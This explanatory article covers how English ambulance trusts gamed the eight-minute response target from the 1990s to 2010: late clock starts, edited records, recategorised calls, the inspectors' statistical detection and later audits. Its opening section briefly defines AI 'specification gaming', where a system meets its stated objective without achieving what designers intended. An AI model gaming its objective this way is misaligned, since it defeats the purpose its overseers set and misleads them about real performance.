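# Gaming of the eight-minute ambulance response target in England

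## The eight-minute target and how it was timed, 1974 to 2002

The eight-minute target required each ambulance trust in England (the public body that ran the emergency ambulance service for an area) to get a response to 75% of its most urgent calls within eight minutes. The government announced the target in 1996 and gave trusts until March 2001 to meet it. From 2002 it counted heavily in a published rating of every trust, and a bad enough rating put the chief executive's job at risk. Reported response times then improved sharply, and auditors found that some of the improvement came from the way trusts recorded times and sorted calls.

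This is usually called gaming, which means improving the measured result, including by falsifying it, in ways that defeat the purpose of the measure. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, give "hitting the target and missing the point" as an example. They link gaming to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who analysed the British government's failure to control inflation through money-supply targets. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. In AI research, "specification gaming" means that an AI system satisfies its stated objective without achieving what the designers intended.

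### From a 999 call to a response time

A call to 999, the British emergency number, goes to an ambulance control room. A call taker asks where the patient is and what is wrong, then assigns the call a level of urgency. A dispatcher sends a vehicle, which arrives some minutes later. The patient waits throughout, but the response time includes only the time between two recorded moments, and someone has to choose which moments to use.

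Until 1998 ambulance services differed on when to start the clock. In answer to a question from the MP Lynne Jones, the health minister Alan Milburn said that from 1 April 1998 the clock started once the call taker had the caller's telephone number, the exact location of the incident and the nature of the chief complaint (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 May 1998 vol 312 c431W*, 1998). Three weeks later Jones suggested timing responses from the moment somebody calls the service. Milburn replied that "this would not be sensible" (Hansard, *HC Deb 09 June 1998 vol 313 c537W*, 1998). He said that an expert advisory group had developed the requirements and that they had wide support in consultation.

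This rule had some justification, since an ambulance crew needs an address before it can set off. But the official figure left out the time spent answering the call and questioning the caller, so a response recorded as eight minutes could reach the patient nine or ten minutes after the call came in. The rule also made the start of the clock depend on when control room staff judged that they had enough information.

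According to the official definition in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009), the clock stopped when an emergency vehicle dispatched by the ambulance service arrived at the scene. This could be a paramedic's motorbike or car. The clock also stopped for an approved "first responder" whom the service did not employ, such as a doctor, police officer or firefighter. This makes sense for a patient whose heart has stopped, because getting someone there quickly with a defibrillator matters more than how soon a vehicle with a stretcher arrives.

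### From the 1974 standards to Category A

In 1974 the National Health Service (NHS) took over ambulances from local authorities and found that standards varied from place to place for no good reason. National standards followed, known in the service as the ORCON standards after the operational research consultancy study behind them. According to Bevan and Hamblin, metropolitan services had to reach 50% of emergency calls within 7 minutes and 95% within 14, while services elsewhere had 8 and 20 minutes.

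Ambulance response times "have always been recommended rather than mandatory", the health minister Stephen Dorrell said in Hansard's *HC Deb 21 January 1991 vol 184 cc74-5W* (1991). NHS managers had just reclassified ambulance services as urban or rural by population density. They had loosened the urban standards slightly because of traffic and tightened the rural ones because roads had improved. By late 1996, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 18 November 1996 vol 285 c405W* (1996), every service in England was expected to reach half of its emergency calls within 8 minutes, and 95% within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones.

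These standards treated all emergency calls alike. A broken wrist counted for as much as a cardiac arrest, and a service could meet the 50% standard by reaching the nearer half of its patients, whoever they were. A steering group reviewed the standards and in July 1996 recommended that services rank calls by clinical need. Ministers agreed. Trained control-room staff could safely do the ranking with either of two approved systems, the health minister John Horam said in Hansard's *HC Deb 14 October 1996 vol 282 c758W* (1996), and four services planned to begin in April 1997. Each category of call had its own standard:

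| Category | Meaning | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A | May be immediately life-threatening | 75% within 8 minutes by March 2001 |
| B | Serious but not immediately life-threatening | 95% within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) |
| C | Neither | Same as B |

Most services were far from meeting the target. According to a consumer magazine's analysis for 1999–2000, reported in The Independent's *Ambulance service 'is slower than in 1995'*, Staffordshire reached 87.4% of its most urgent calls within eight minutes, London reached 35.8%, and only just over half of all services had introduced the new ranking of calls. The Department of Health disputed the analysis and said that four services already met the target. Bevan and Hamblin count three services that met it in 2000–01, the year of the deadline.

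The government set the time limit and the percentage of calls that had to meet it, but each trust decided which calls belonged in Category A. Bevan and Hood report that the share of emergency calls in Category A ranged from under 10% at some trusts to over 50% at others, and Bevan and Hamblin found that a fivefold difference persisted from 2001 to 2005. Differences in how ill people were could hardly account for a gap that large. It is not obvious whether a narrow or a wide category improved a trust's figures more. A narrow category left fewer calls to reach quickly, while a wide one may have included many easy calls close to an ambulance station. Either way, two trusts that both reported 75% could have been serving quite different groups of patients.

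### Why eight minutes

The government based its case for the target on heart attacks. In Hansard's *HC Deb 09 February 2001 vol 362 c716W* (2001), the health minister Gisela Stuart said that reaching the 75% "milestone" could save 1,800 lives a year among people under 75. The word "milestone" suggests a higher eventual goal, and The Independent reported that an expert panel had advised in 1996 that ambulances could save 3,000 heart attack victims a year by reaching 90% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes.

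Bevan and Hamblin find support for the 1,800 figure in a Scottish study, although it was published in June 2001, after the deadline had passed. Pell, Sirel and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of reducing ambulance response times on deaths from out of hospital*, studied cardiac arrests, in which the heart stops pumping and the patient dies without prompt treatment. They had complete data on 10,554 arrests between 1991 and 1998 that happened before an ambulance crew arrived and that the crew reached within 15 minutes. Of these patients, 653 (6%) survived to leave hospital.

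The researchers fitted a statistical model to half of the cases, checked it against the other half, and used it to estimate how many more patients would have survived if crews had arrived faster. They estimated that survival would have been 8% if crews had reached 90% of patients within 8 minutes. If crews had reached the same share within 5 minutes, it would have been 10% or 11%, depending on whether faster arrival also made patients more likely to be suitable for a defibrillator shock. Among the 5,280 arrests in the half used for checking, they estimated that 422 or 443 patients would have survived under the 8-minute standard, compared with the 327 who did. The researchers thought these estimates were low because faster crews would also reach some people with chest pain before their hearts stopped, and a third of patients survived when a crew was already there.

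On this evidence, speed mattered, and eight minutes was better than fourteen. *Performance measurement and the UK emergency ambulance service* (Wankhade, 2011) cites the study by Pell and colleagues among several that it says found a benefit only at five minutes or less, but that is not what they estimated.

However, the study supports the target less directly than it first appears to. Pell and colleagues timed responses from the emergency call itself, whereas the English clock started later. They modelled reaching 90% of calls within the time limit, whereas the target required 75%. They also shortened every response time in proportion, so patients whom crews already reached in six or seven minutes gained too. In the model, survival does not drop suddenly at eight minutes. The target, though, gave full credit for a response at 7 minutes 59 seconds and none at 8 minutes 1 second, so a trust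 could meet it by speeding up only the calls that were narrowly late, which would save fewer lives than the model implies.

Later research has not settled the size of the benefit. *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival* (Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 studies covering 691,056 patients and rated the evidence for a link as of very low certainty. Its pooled analysis of 27 cardiac arrest studies found no clear association in either direction. Such studies are hard to interpret because services tend to send their fastest response to the sickest patients, which can make speed look useless or even harmful. Quick defibrillation very probably helps someone whose heart has stopped, but the figure of 1,800 lives is much less certain.

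### Star ratings

The target was weakly enforced in its first years. This changed after the Department of Health introduced star ratings, annual scores of zero to three stars, for hospital trusts in 2001 and extended them to ambulance trusts in 2002. The last ratings came out in 2005. Each score depended on a few "key targets" and a longer list of lesser measures, the "balanced scorecard".

The eight-minute target was a key target for ambulance trusts. So was a requirement to reach 95% of Category A calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural), which put some limit on how long the remaining patients could wait. Until the final year, the standard for Category B and C calls sat in the scorecard. Bevan and Hamblin give the scoring for 2004–05 and say that the Category A thresholds hardly changed over the life of the ratings:

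| Category A calls reached within 8 minutes | Verdict | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | Achieved | 0 |
| 65% to 74% | Underachieved | 2 |
| Below 65% | Significantly underachieved | 6 |

Six points meant zero stars, so a trust that fell below 65% on this measure got a zero rating however well it did on everything else. Of the 28 trusts that Bevan and Hamblin could follow through the period without a merger, 17 were below 65% in 2000–01.

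The government publicly named zero-rated trusts as failing. Ambulance managers had already seen this happen to hospitals in 2001, when the health secretary called the first 12 zero-rated hospitals the "dirty dozen" and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars received public praise and "earned autonomy", which meant looser central supervision. The trusts themselves supplied much of the data behind the ratings.

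### How to report 75% without a faster ambulance

To illustrate the temptation, suppose a trust receives 100 Category A calls in a month. Its crews reach 60 within eight minutes, miss the limit by less than 90 seconds on 17, and miss it by more than that on the other 23. The true figure is 60%, so the trust would get zero stars.

| What the trust does | Calls counted as on time | Calls counted in Category A | Reported result |
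|---|---|---|---|
| Reports correctly | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Starts the clock 90 seconds late | 77 | 100 | 77% |
| Moves 20 late calls out of Category A | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| Edits 15 late records to show eight minutes or less | 75 | 100 | 75% |

No ambulance arrives sooner in any of these rows. Auditors later found all three methods in use.

Starting the clock late affects every call without anyone having to alter individual records. It can also pass for a generous reading of the official rule, since some callers do take a long time to explain where they are. Editing a record is harder to explain away, but it takes fewer changes than recategorisation, meaning a change to the urgency recorded for a call, because an edited call is added to the successes while a recategorised call is only removed from the total. Recategorisation can also make a late call count as on time, since a ten-minute response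 is late in Category A but well within the limit for Category B.

Escaping a zero rating would take even fewer edits. Changing five records would raise this trust to 65% and cut its penalty from six points to two.

Ambulance trusts misreported response times even before star ratings raised the stakes. An inquiry into the East Anglian Ambulance NHS Trust published its report on 2 March 1999, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 March 1999 vol 327 c196W* (1999). The trade magazine Health Service Journal (HSJ) said the independent inquiry had criticised the trust for "overstating" its response times, in an item listed under *All Health Service Journal articles in 1999-04-01* (1999). Overstatement can come from bad record-keeping as well as from intent, but the trust was under pressure at the time, and HSJ (2000) later described "public concern about its performance" as the background to the inquiry.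 By April 2000, two years before the first star ratings for ambulance trusts, the trust was narrowly meeting the old national standards, reaching 51.2% of emergencies within eight minutes against the required 50%.

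## Star ratings and the first evidence of gaming, 2002 to 2004

Once star ratings were on the way, reported response times for the most urgent calls improved fast. Three trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Bevan and Hamblin compare this with the other standards for emergency calls, which mattered less to the ratings or did not count at all:

| | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
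|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts reaching 75% of Category A calls within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Lowest and highest trust on that measure | 42–87% | 57–88% | 67–86% | 56–87% | 68–88% |
| Trusts reaching 95% of Category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes (key target) | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| Trusts reaching 95% of Category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes (scorecard until 2004) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
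| Trusts reaching 75% of Category B and C calls within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Trusts improved most on the target that carried the heaviest penalty for failure. The lowest percentage of Category A calls that any trust reached within eight minutes rose from 42% to 68%, just above the 65% threshold below which a trust got zero stars. The lowest percentage of Category B and C calls reached within eight minutes fell from 35% to 27%. The number of trusts meeting the slower standard for these calls also fell, although the final year's figure is not quite comparable because it covers only April to September 2004.

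None of this is evidence of cheating, since a service that ranks calls by urgency might well keep someone with a broken wrist waiting longer. But some trusts seem to have made less urgent patients wait too long. The Farnham Herald reported that inspectors found the Hampshire trust had pursued response times at the expense of patient care, and that some non-emergency patients waited up to six hours.

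### Were 28 trusts already meeting the target?

In March 2002 the health minister Hazel Blears told Parliament that 28 of the 32 trusts were achieving the target at the end of February (Hansard, 2002). But Bevan and Hamblin count only 13 for the year that ended a few weeks later.

Both numbers could be right, because Blears was quoting provisional management information about a point in time, while the count of 13 covers a full year. A trust that reached 65% of its Category A calls within eight minutes for ten months and 80% for the last two would average 67.5% over the year if calls came in evenly. It would meet the target in February but miss it for 2001–02.

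However, this cannot be the whole explanation. If 28 trusts had reached 75% by February 2002 and stayed there, about 28 would have met the target in 2002–03, but only 17 did. Either several trusts improved briefly around the end of the year and then slipped back, or the provisional figures overstated performance.

Trusts that missed the target came under pressure from strategic health authorities, the regional bodies that managed their performance, as well as from the ratings. The health minister David Lammy told Parliament in October 2002 that any such trust had to produce a recovery plan with its authority. He also said that in 1996 only one trust had performed at the level of the current targets (Hansard, 2002).

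### The figures from Staffordshire

Staffordshire was the first ambulance service to report meeting the target. The Department of Health asked researchers at the University of Sheffield to find out how it did this and whether its numbers were true. Turner and Nicholl reported in June 2002, in *The Performance of Staffordshire Ambulance Service*.

In 1997 the number of responses dropped abruptly after nine minutes. Once the new standards had made clear that the limit was eight minutes, the drop moved to eight minutes. Two comparison services had no such abrupt drop.

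Turner and Nicholl found problems with two innocent explanations. One was that Staffordshire had parked its ambulances so that most patients were either under eight minutes away or well over, but the distances to patients did not show the gap this would have produced. The other was that crews sped up when they were about to be late, but then it was unclear why they did not always drive that fast. The researchers also found that between 1995 and 1997 the median response time fell from nine minutes to seven, while the median time crews spent at the scene rose from 11 minutes to 15. Some of the time saved on the journey had apparently just been recorded as time at the scene.

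They attributed part of the step to how the control room checked its records. Crews sometimes forgot to report their arrival, which made the recorded time too long. Staff therefore reviewed every response recorded as just over eight minutes and shortened the time if the crew had arrived earlier. They had no need to review a response recorded as six minutes, even if the crew had taken five. The dispatch software also prompted staff to call the crew as eight minutes approached. These practices can produce a step at eight minutes even if every edit is correct.

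But not every recorded time was believable. In a sample of 271 calls, each extra kilometre between the ambulance and the patient added only 0.7 minutes to the recorded response time. That implies a road speed of more than 70 miles per hour, compared with about 45 for another ambulance service using the same calculation. Of 29 responses by "first responders" working alone, only two took longer than eight minutes. Excluding these 29 responses lowered the implied speed, but it was still more than 60 miles per hour.

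Despite this, Turner and Nicholl judged that Staffordshire really was reaching at least 75% of emergencies within eight minutes. They had evidence of changes that should have made the service faster. Control staff now sent a vehicle within about a minute of the call instead of two or three, and crews waited at 42 posts around the county, chosen according to where and when emergencies usually happened. The proportion of responses that took 19 minutes or longer had also fallen, from over 5% to between 1% and 2%.

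It is less clear that more patients survived. Of the 311 people with cardiac arrests whom the researchers could trace, six (1.9%) left hospital alive, a rate similar to that in the one British study that had counted patients in the same way. The sample was small and included people who were plainly dead when the crew arrived, so it is weak evidence about the value of speed. But there was no sign that the fastest ambulance service in England had unusually good survival.

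The Sheffield study found both real improvement and data that looked doctored in the same place, so a suspicious pattern in a trust's records did not mean that its ambulances were slow.

### The inspectors' findings

The Commission for Health Improvement (CHI), England's health service inspectorate, found altered response times while reviewing how individual trusts managed the quality of their care. The problem was public by October 2002, when the trade journal HSJ published *CHI review of Dorset shines light on response-time 'fiddles'* (2002). In November a committee of MPs took evidence from the Staffordshire service. Bevan and Hamblin note that evidence to the committee that year raised concerns about what counted as Category A and when the clock started and stopped.

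CHI found that at least three trusts (West Yorkshire, South Yorkshire and West Midlands) had deliberately changed recorded times to meet the target, according to Public Finance's *Trusts misreported response times*.

CHI then reanalysed the response times of every ambulance service in England. Richard Hamblin, who did the analysis, later described it in his paper with Bevan. It relied on the idea that if nobody interferes with the records, the number of responses should tail off gradually as times get longer. There is no natural reason for a sudden drop between 8:00 and 8:01.

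Where CHI saw a clear break at eight minutes, it estimated its size. It fitted a regression line to the falling number of calls with recorded response times between 7:01 and 8:00, giving more weight to times with more calls. It then extended the line to predict the number of calls between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared this with the number the trust had recorded.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trust has 2,000 Category A calls and reports that it reached 76% of them on time. Its records for the minute before the limit look like this:

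| Recorded time | 7:01–7:10 | 7:11–7:20 | 7:21–7:30 | 7:31–7:40 | 7:41–7:50 | 7:51–8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 61 | 57 | 57 | 53 | 53 | 49 |

The numbers fall by about two calls every ten seconds. If that continues, there should be about 252 calls between 8:01 and 9:00, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 220 to 280. The trust recorded 192, about 60 fewer than expected. If staff rewrote all the missing calls as on time, they added three percentage points to the result, and the true figure would be 73%.

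In most trusts where CHI judged the break significant, the recorded number fell outside the prediction interval. The test is probably better at showing that something was wrong than at measuring how much. The example assumes that staff gave the missing calls times earlier than 7:01. If they had entered 7:55 instead, those calls would have been part of the data used to draw the line, which would have made the prediction too high and overstated the number of missing calls.

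The shape of the break varied between trusts. Some had a slight step at eight minutes, some had a bulge just before it, and one had a large spike at exactly eight minutes. Another had a spike at every minute, which Bevan and Hamblin attribute to bad record-keeping rather than gaming. Its systems were so poor that staff entered many response times by hand, to the nearest minute.

Even honest rounding raises a trust's reported performance, though. A response that took 8 minutes 20 seconds is rounded to eight minutes and counts as on time, but no on-time response becomes late, since one that took 7 minutes 40 seconds is also rounded to eight. A trust with spikes at every minute may therefore have reported too high a figure without intending to mislead anyone.

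### A third of trusts

*Ambulance Trusts Give Bogus 999 Figures* (2003), a notice in the American trade magazine Firehouse that March, cited CHI as saying that half of all English trusts had submitted false figures. CHI's report, published in September, put the share at a third. According to Public Finance's *Ambulance trusts fudge response data* (2003), changes to recorded response times had improved those trusts' results by between 2% and 6%. Bevan and Hamblin call such manual edits "corrections", without implying that the new times were right.

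CHI blamed loose guidelines, poor understanding of the software, over-simple targets and fear of failure. Its acting chief executive, Jocelyn Cornwell, said that the most common reason seemed to be a culture in which staff felt under pressure "to give the right answer", or in which loyalty to the trust turned into "misplaced zeal". This account does not suggest that managers commonly ordered staff to falsify records, and a spike in the data cannot show who made the edits or why. The Staffordshire study suggests that at least some of the edits were genuine corrections, made only where they would help meet the target.

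When the MP Chris Grayling asked in Parliament what CHI had found, the health minister Rosie Winterton said her department "welcomed" the report. She mentioned the public's regard for ambulance services and the rising number of emergency calls, but not the altered times (Hansard, 2003).

### Recategorised calls and relocated ambulances

Staff at many trusts alleged a different kind of gaming to CHI. They said control rooms put a call in Category A if they thought a crew could get there within eight minutes, and in Category B or C if not. They also said some trusts changed the category after the job. CHI found hard evidence of this only once, and that trust stopped.

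That is weak evidence that the practice was rare, because it would have been hard to prove. Trusts decided for themselves what counted as life-threatening, and their definitions differed widely, so an inspector looking at a single call could seldom say that its category was wrong. CHI's statistical test would not have helped much with calls that staff sorted in advance. A dispatcher's guess about arrival time could be off by a minute or two in either direction, so the records would show a gradual change around eight minutes rather than a sharp break.

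The categories could also harm patients even when nobody manipulated them. A family doctor's urgent request for an ambulance did not count as Category A, so a trust could give it lower priority. Bevan and Hood report that the rules sometimes put patients in urgent need behind less serious Category A cases.

Staff also alleged that some trusts had moved ambulances from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. Unlike altering records, this would give more patients in towns a faster response, but people in rural areas would wait longer. Bevan and Hamblin doubt that the target's designers would have found that acceptable.

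The requirement to reach 95% of Category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes gave rural patients some protection. Reported results on that measure improved slightly over the period, and the lowest figure for any trust rose from 83% to 90%. So if trusts did move ambulances, they do not seem to have left many more of the sickest patients with very long waits. A trust could still abandon a thinly populated district without breaching the standard if the district produced fewer than 5% of its calls. Staffordshire, meanwhile, had moved its ambulances around a great deal and had fewer very slow responses than before.

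### How much of the improvement was real

Edited times explain only a small part of the improvement. CHI estimated that the corrections added at most six percentage points, and two-thirds of trusts showed no sign of them. Bevan and Hamblin put the gains since 1999 at up to 20 points, and London rose from 40% to 75.1%, far more than corrections could explain. A six-point gain could still decide a trust's rating.

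There is also evidence that trusts made real changes to how they worked. In Essex, new managers bought vehicles and equipment, improved staffing and trained emergency care practitioners. The Wales Audit Office's *Ambulance Services in Wales* (2006) cited London and East Anglia as failing services that had recovered. According to Bevan and Hamblin, it attributed their recovery to sound planning and strong management of the changes.

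Other parts of the United Kingdom adopted the same target but did not publish star ratings. England as a whole reached 75% from 2003 onwards. In 2005–06 Scotland reached 58.5% and Northern Ireland 51%. Wales stayed below 60%, and its government lowered the target in response, to 65% in 2004 and 60% in 2005. Wales is the best comparison because it had the same 2001 deadline as England. Northern Ireland's deadline was 2005, and Scotland's was later still. Differences in how calls were classified do not explain the gap between Wales and England. Auditors checked 471,000 Welsh calls and found that English rules would have changed the number in Category A by only 0.6%. Lack of money does not explain the gap either, because the Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England.

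Even if every English trust had inflated its result by six points, England would have been about nine points ahead of Wales. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that the threat to trusts' reputations produced a substantial improvement, and the figures support this if edited times are the only gaming considered. But the same threat gave English trusts a reason to game the figures, and comparing England with Wales cannot separate the two effects. Three years earlier, Bevan and Hood thought that nobody could tell how much of the improvement was genuine.

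The main reason for doubt is that the six-point ceiling does not include late clock starts. These shorten every recorded response time alike, so they leave no break in the figures at eight minutes. The Welsh targets give a rough idea of the effect. By 2006 they were 60% of Category A calls within eight minutes, 70% within nine and 75% within ten, so the Welsh government evidently thought an extra minute was worth around ten points. On that basis, starting the clock 30 seconds late would add about five points. Starting it two minutes late would add about 15, roughly the whole gap between England and Wales, but only if every English trust had done it.

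Some trusts may have had both late-starting clocks and altered times. According to Public Finance, the 2006 audit found clocks that started late or disagreed with each other in West Yorkshire, South Yorkshire and West Midlands, the same three trusts where CHI had earlier found altered times.

Still, starting the clock late probably does not explain most of the national improvement. If trusts had begun to start the clock later for all emergency calls, they would have appeared faster for Category B and C calls too, but those figures hardly changed. Trusts could have delayed the clock only for Category A calls, or a real decline in the other categories could have hidden the effect. The flat figures also do not rule out that trusts had been starting the clock late all along. That would have improved their results in both 2000–01 and 2004–05, so the size of the improvement would be roughly right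 but the reported 75% would be too high.

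## Later audits and changes to the target, 2005 to 2026

Star ratings ended in 2005, but the eight-minute target and the misreporting continued. Over the next twelve years the government changed how trusts ranked calls, when the clock started and who could alter the software, and finally dropped the target.

### The 2005 review

In May 2004 the Department of Health asked Peter Bradley, chief executive of the London Ambulance Service, to review ambulance services in England, partly to address concerns that trusts applied the response standards inconsistently. The department published his conclusions in *Taking Healthcare to the Patient* (2005), which recommended starting the clock when a call reaches the control room, a rule known as call connect. This would match the patient's wait more closely and leave trusts little room to interpret the rule differently. In a foreword the health minister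 Lord Warner promised "no hidden dimensions to this target".

The Department had already acted on the other big inconsistency by requiring all trusts to rank calls in the same way from April 2005. According to the NHS Information Centre's *Ambulance Services, England, 2007-08* (2008), Category A incidents then rose 29% in a year, from 1.27 million to 1.64 million, while all emergency incidents rose 5%. Presumably many trusts had been using a narrower definition of "life-threatening" than the new national one.

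The percentage of life-threatening calls that ambulances reached within eight minutes fell from 76.2% the previous year, but the number rose by nearly a quarter of a million, entirely because more calls were counted as Category A. This made the results easy to misread. The Information Centre's chief executive called the increase "encouraging", as Kirby reported in *Ambulance trusts 'reported 999 response times incorrectly'* (2006). If trusts had kept up the previous year's percentage, they would have reached 1.25 million of the 1.64 million calls, slightly more than they did.

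Bevan and Hamblin ask why the review did not clarify what counted as life-threatening or recommend any scrutiny to counter gaming. The first criticism seems harsh, given the common ranking of calls, but the second looked justified within a year.

### The Department of Health audit of 2006

In 2006, according to Bevan and Hamblin, the NHS counter-fraud service heard from whistle-blowers at one trust. The Department then audited all 31 trusts and announced in August that six had misreported their response times. Public Finance gives the auditors' findings for each:

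| Trust | Late or unsynchronised clocks | Mishandled data, mainly recategorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cumbria | Yes | |
| South Yorkshire | Yes | |
| West Yorkshire | Yes | |
| West Midlands | Yes | Yes |
| Staffordshire | | Yes |
| West Country | | Yes |

CHI had already caught at least three of the six, the two Yorkshire trusts and West Midlands, altering times.

The clock problems were of two kinds. Some systems started the clock only after the call taker had made a detailed diagnosis, which the auditors thought was deliberate. In others, the computers that recorded different stages of the call showed different times. If the computer that logs arrivals runs a minute behind the one that logs calls, every response looks a minute faster than it was. Such a mismatch can be accidental, and an accidental one could just as easily make a trust look slower. The published findings do not show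 which trusts had which problem.

The recategorisation is harder to excuse. The auditors found that staff had mostly changed the priority they first gave calls to fit the response time achieved. CHI had found firm evidence of this only once.

The Information Centre cut its national figure for 2005–06 from 75.3% to an estimated 74.0%, a difference of about 21,000 calls, which meant that England had missed the 75% target. If the six trusts handled a fifth of England's Category A calls, roughly their share of the country's trusts, they had overstated their results by an average of six or seven percentage points. That would be slightly more than CHI's estimate for the worst cases of edited times, and enough to determine whether many trusts met the target.

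Lord Warner said the irregularities affected only a minority of trusts and had not compromised patient safety, and that all trusts were now reporting correctly. He asked the six trusts to consider disciplinary action, and the Department promised follow-up audits.

### Staffordshire's defence

Staffordshire's presence on the list was awkward because its chief executive had told MPs in 2002 about gaming by other trusts. He left in March 2006, a few months before the Department published its findings.

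Michael Fabricant, a Conservative MP, defended the trust in an undated statement, *WHITEHALL ATTACK ON STAFFS AMBULANCE*, and called the accusation of fiddling "completely unfounded". He said he had learned that the error was less than 0.5% and made no material difference. He accused the government of trying to justify a takeover of the Staffordshire service by its West Midlands neighbour, which was itself on the list under both headings.

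An error that small would not have changed whether Staffordshire met the target, because the trust had long reported results well above 75%. But Fabricant was campaigning against the merger, and he did not explain what the 0.5% measured, which could be the effect on the trust's result or the share of calls with a wrong category. A small effect also does not explain why staff were changing categories to fit response times.

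Fabricant also said that Staffordshire had been 4.5 times more likely than West Midlands to save heart attack victims. The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Staffordshire Ambulance Service NHS Trust* (2008) reports that reviewers of the trust's 2004–05 clinical report found that the trust had counted some terminally ill patients as cardiac arrests and had no uniform definition of a restored heartbeat. Counting the terminally ill would have made the trust's success rate look worse, but without a shared definition, comparing that rate with another trust's means little.

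The Healthcare Commission opened this investigation because of concerns about medicines and patient safety, not the 2006 audit. In its summary, the commission accepted that Staffordshire had consistently exceeded the national response standards for five years. But it found that the trust had illegally supplied controlled drugs to its volunteer first responders. The trust also let these volunteers drive through red lights and exceed speed limits by up to 20 miles per hour without advanced driver training. As demand grew, it moved resources away from staff education.

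The Commission blamed "complacency at a strategic level", caused by the trust's success against the response targets. The trust's board, the regional health authority and the local bodies that paid for the service had not asked searching questions. Even accurate figures could have this effect, because excellent response times made people less inclined to check whether the trust ran other parts of its service badly.

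### The altered records in Wiltshire

The Department's audit seems to have missed at least one trust. In 2007 the Audit Commission, which audited local public bodies, issued a public interest report on the former Wiltshire Ambulance Service. According to Bevan and Hamblin's summary of the report, control room staff manually changed the response times of nearly 600 Category A calls and nearly 90 Category B calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

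Wiltshire was not among the Department's six, although the changes were made while the Department was examining every trust. CHI had already found the Wiltshire trust to be one of the worst offenders for this kind of editing, and the trust had changed leadership at least twice since then. The Audit Commission said people had "both the motive and opportunity" because managers' jobs depended on targets and the data were easy to manipulate.

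A rough calculation suggests that the 600 edits affected about 3% of Wiltshire's Category A calls, which is within the range CHI had estimated for altered times elsewhere. Wiltshire and the two neighbours it merged with in 2006 to form the Great Western trust together took about 220,000 emergency calls in 2005–06. The calculation assumes that a quarter of these came from Wiltshire and that the proportion in Category A matched the national figure.

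The Healthcare Commission judged that Great Western "underachieved" on the eight-minute target in 2006–07, according to the Weston Mercury. In 2007–08, 10 of England's 12 ambulance services met the target. Great Western missed it with 72.2%, as did Yorkshire, which had absorbed the West and South Yorkshire trusts, with 73.5%. Both had inherited areas where auditors had found false times. One would expect these results if the earlier figures had hidden slow services, though both services also covered areas with no such history. The enlarged West Midlands service, which now included Staffordshire, reported 80.9%.

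Retrospective changes were not always improper. Board minutes of the London Ambulance Service from early 2006 record that the service needed 80–81% for the rest of the year to meet the target. Staff were checking patients' report forms for responses that had met the target but were not recorded as doing so. The board received assurances that the review was ethical and legal and that the regional health authority supported it. London was not among the six trusts the Department named. Still, a search for responses wrongly recorded as late can only raise the result. To get an accurate figure, staff would also have to look for responses wrongly recorded as on time.

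### Locked software and a new clock

After the 2006 audit, the Department required trusts to get its approval for any relevant change to the computers that recorded response times, starting on 1 April 2007. Software suppliers also agreed to alter control-room systems so that only the supplier could make such a change. These measures dealt with clocks that trusts had deliberately set to start late. They would not necessarily have stopped what happened in Wiltshire, where staff changed individual records rather than the system's settings.

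Recategorisation depended on rules more than software. Under the Information Centre's guidance for 2007–08, trusts had to report a call under the category it had when they activated a response, although staff could still upgrade or downgrade it later if the patient's condition required it. The guidance does not list this rule among that year's changes, so it may well be older. The Centre also told trusts to have arrangements to assure their boards and independent auditors that the data were right.

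Bradley had recommended introducing call connect in April 2007, but the government postponed it by a year to give the newly merged trusts time to prepare, as 4NI's *Government announces investment in ambulances* (2006) explains. The government also offered £25 million for new vehicles, control-room technology and rewards for trusts that improved. The Conservative health spokesman Andrew Lansley complained about the delay and said that performance measures should cover outcomes as well as response times. The new clock took effect on 1 April 2008.

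According to the National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011), the change meant services had to respond 90 seconds faster on average to get the same result. It also gave them a reason to answer calls sooner, since the clock was running while the phone rang. London answered 95% of calls within five seconds, compared with 40% five years earlier.

Reported performance fell surprisingly little, from 77.1% in 2007–08 to 74.3% in 2008–09. At the Welsh rate of about ten percentage points a minute, losing 90 seconds might have lowered it by about 15 points. Unless the Welsh figure is badly wrong, English services did speed up under the new rule. The Information Centre attributed some of the improvement in 2007–08 to trusts preparing for the change, so services had probably begun to speed up earlier.

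### Sending too many vehicles

Call connect also created a new problem, because the clock now ran while the call taker questioned the caller. A dispatcher who waited to learn what was wrong used up part of the eight minutes. Since a late arrival counted against the trust and a cancelled journey did not, it was safer to send a vehicle as soon as the address was clear, or to send several and call off the ones that turned out to be unnecessary.

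The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, blamed both the target and call connect for this over-allocation. In 2009–10 services attended 6.4 million incidents. They sent more than 10 million vehicles and cancelled over 2 million on the way. About 7.9 million vehicles arrived, or 1.2 for each incident. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, said multiple responses had led to "millions of unnecessary ambulance journeys".

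Some of those extra vehicles were justified, because a cardiac arrest needs several responders and a paramedic in a car can start treatment but usually cannot take the patient to hospital. These figures also cover a single year, so they do not show how much of the duplication resulted from call connect. The average cost of an incident rose from £200 in 2007–08 to £220 in 2009–10, but services were also changing in other ways.

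Unlike editing a record, sending too many vehicles may get help to the patient sooner. But it delays help for whoever calls next while the surplus ambulance is heading the wrong way. Because no one has to falsify the response times, an audit of them would find no errors.

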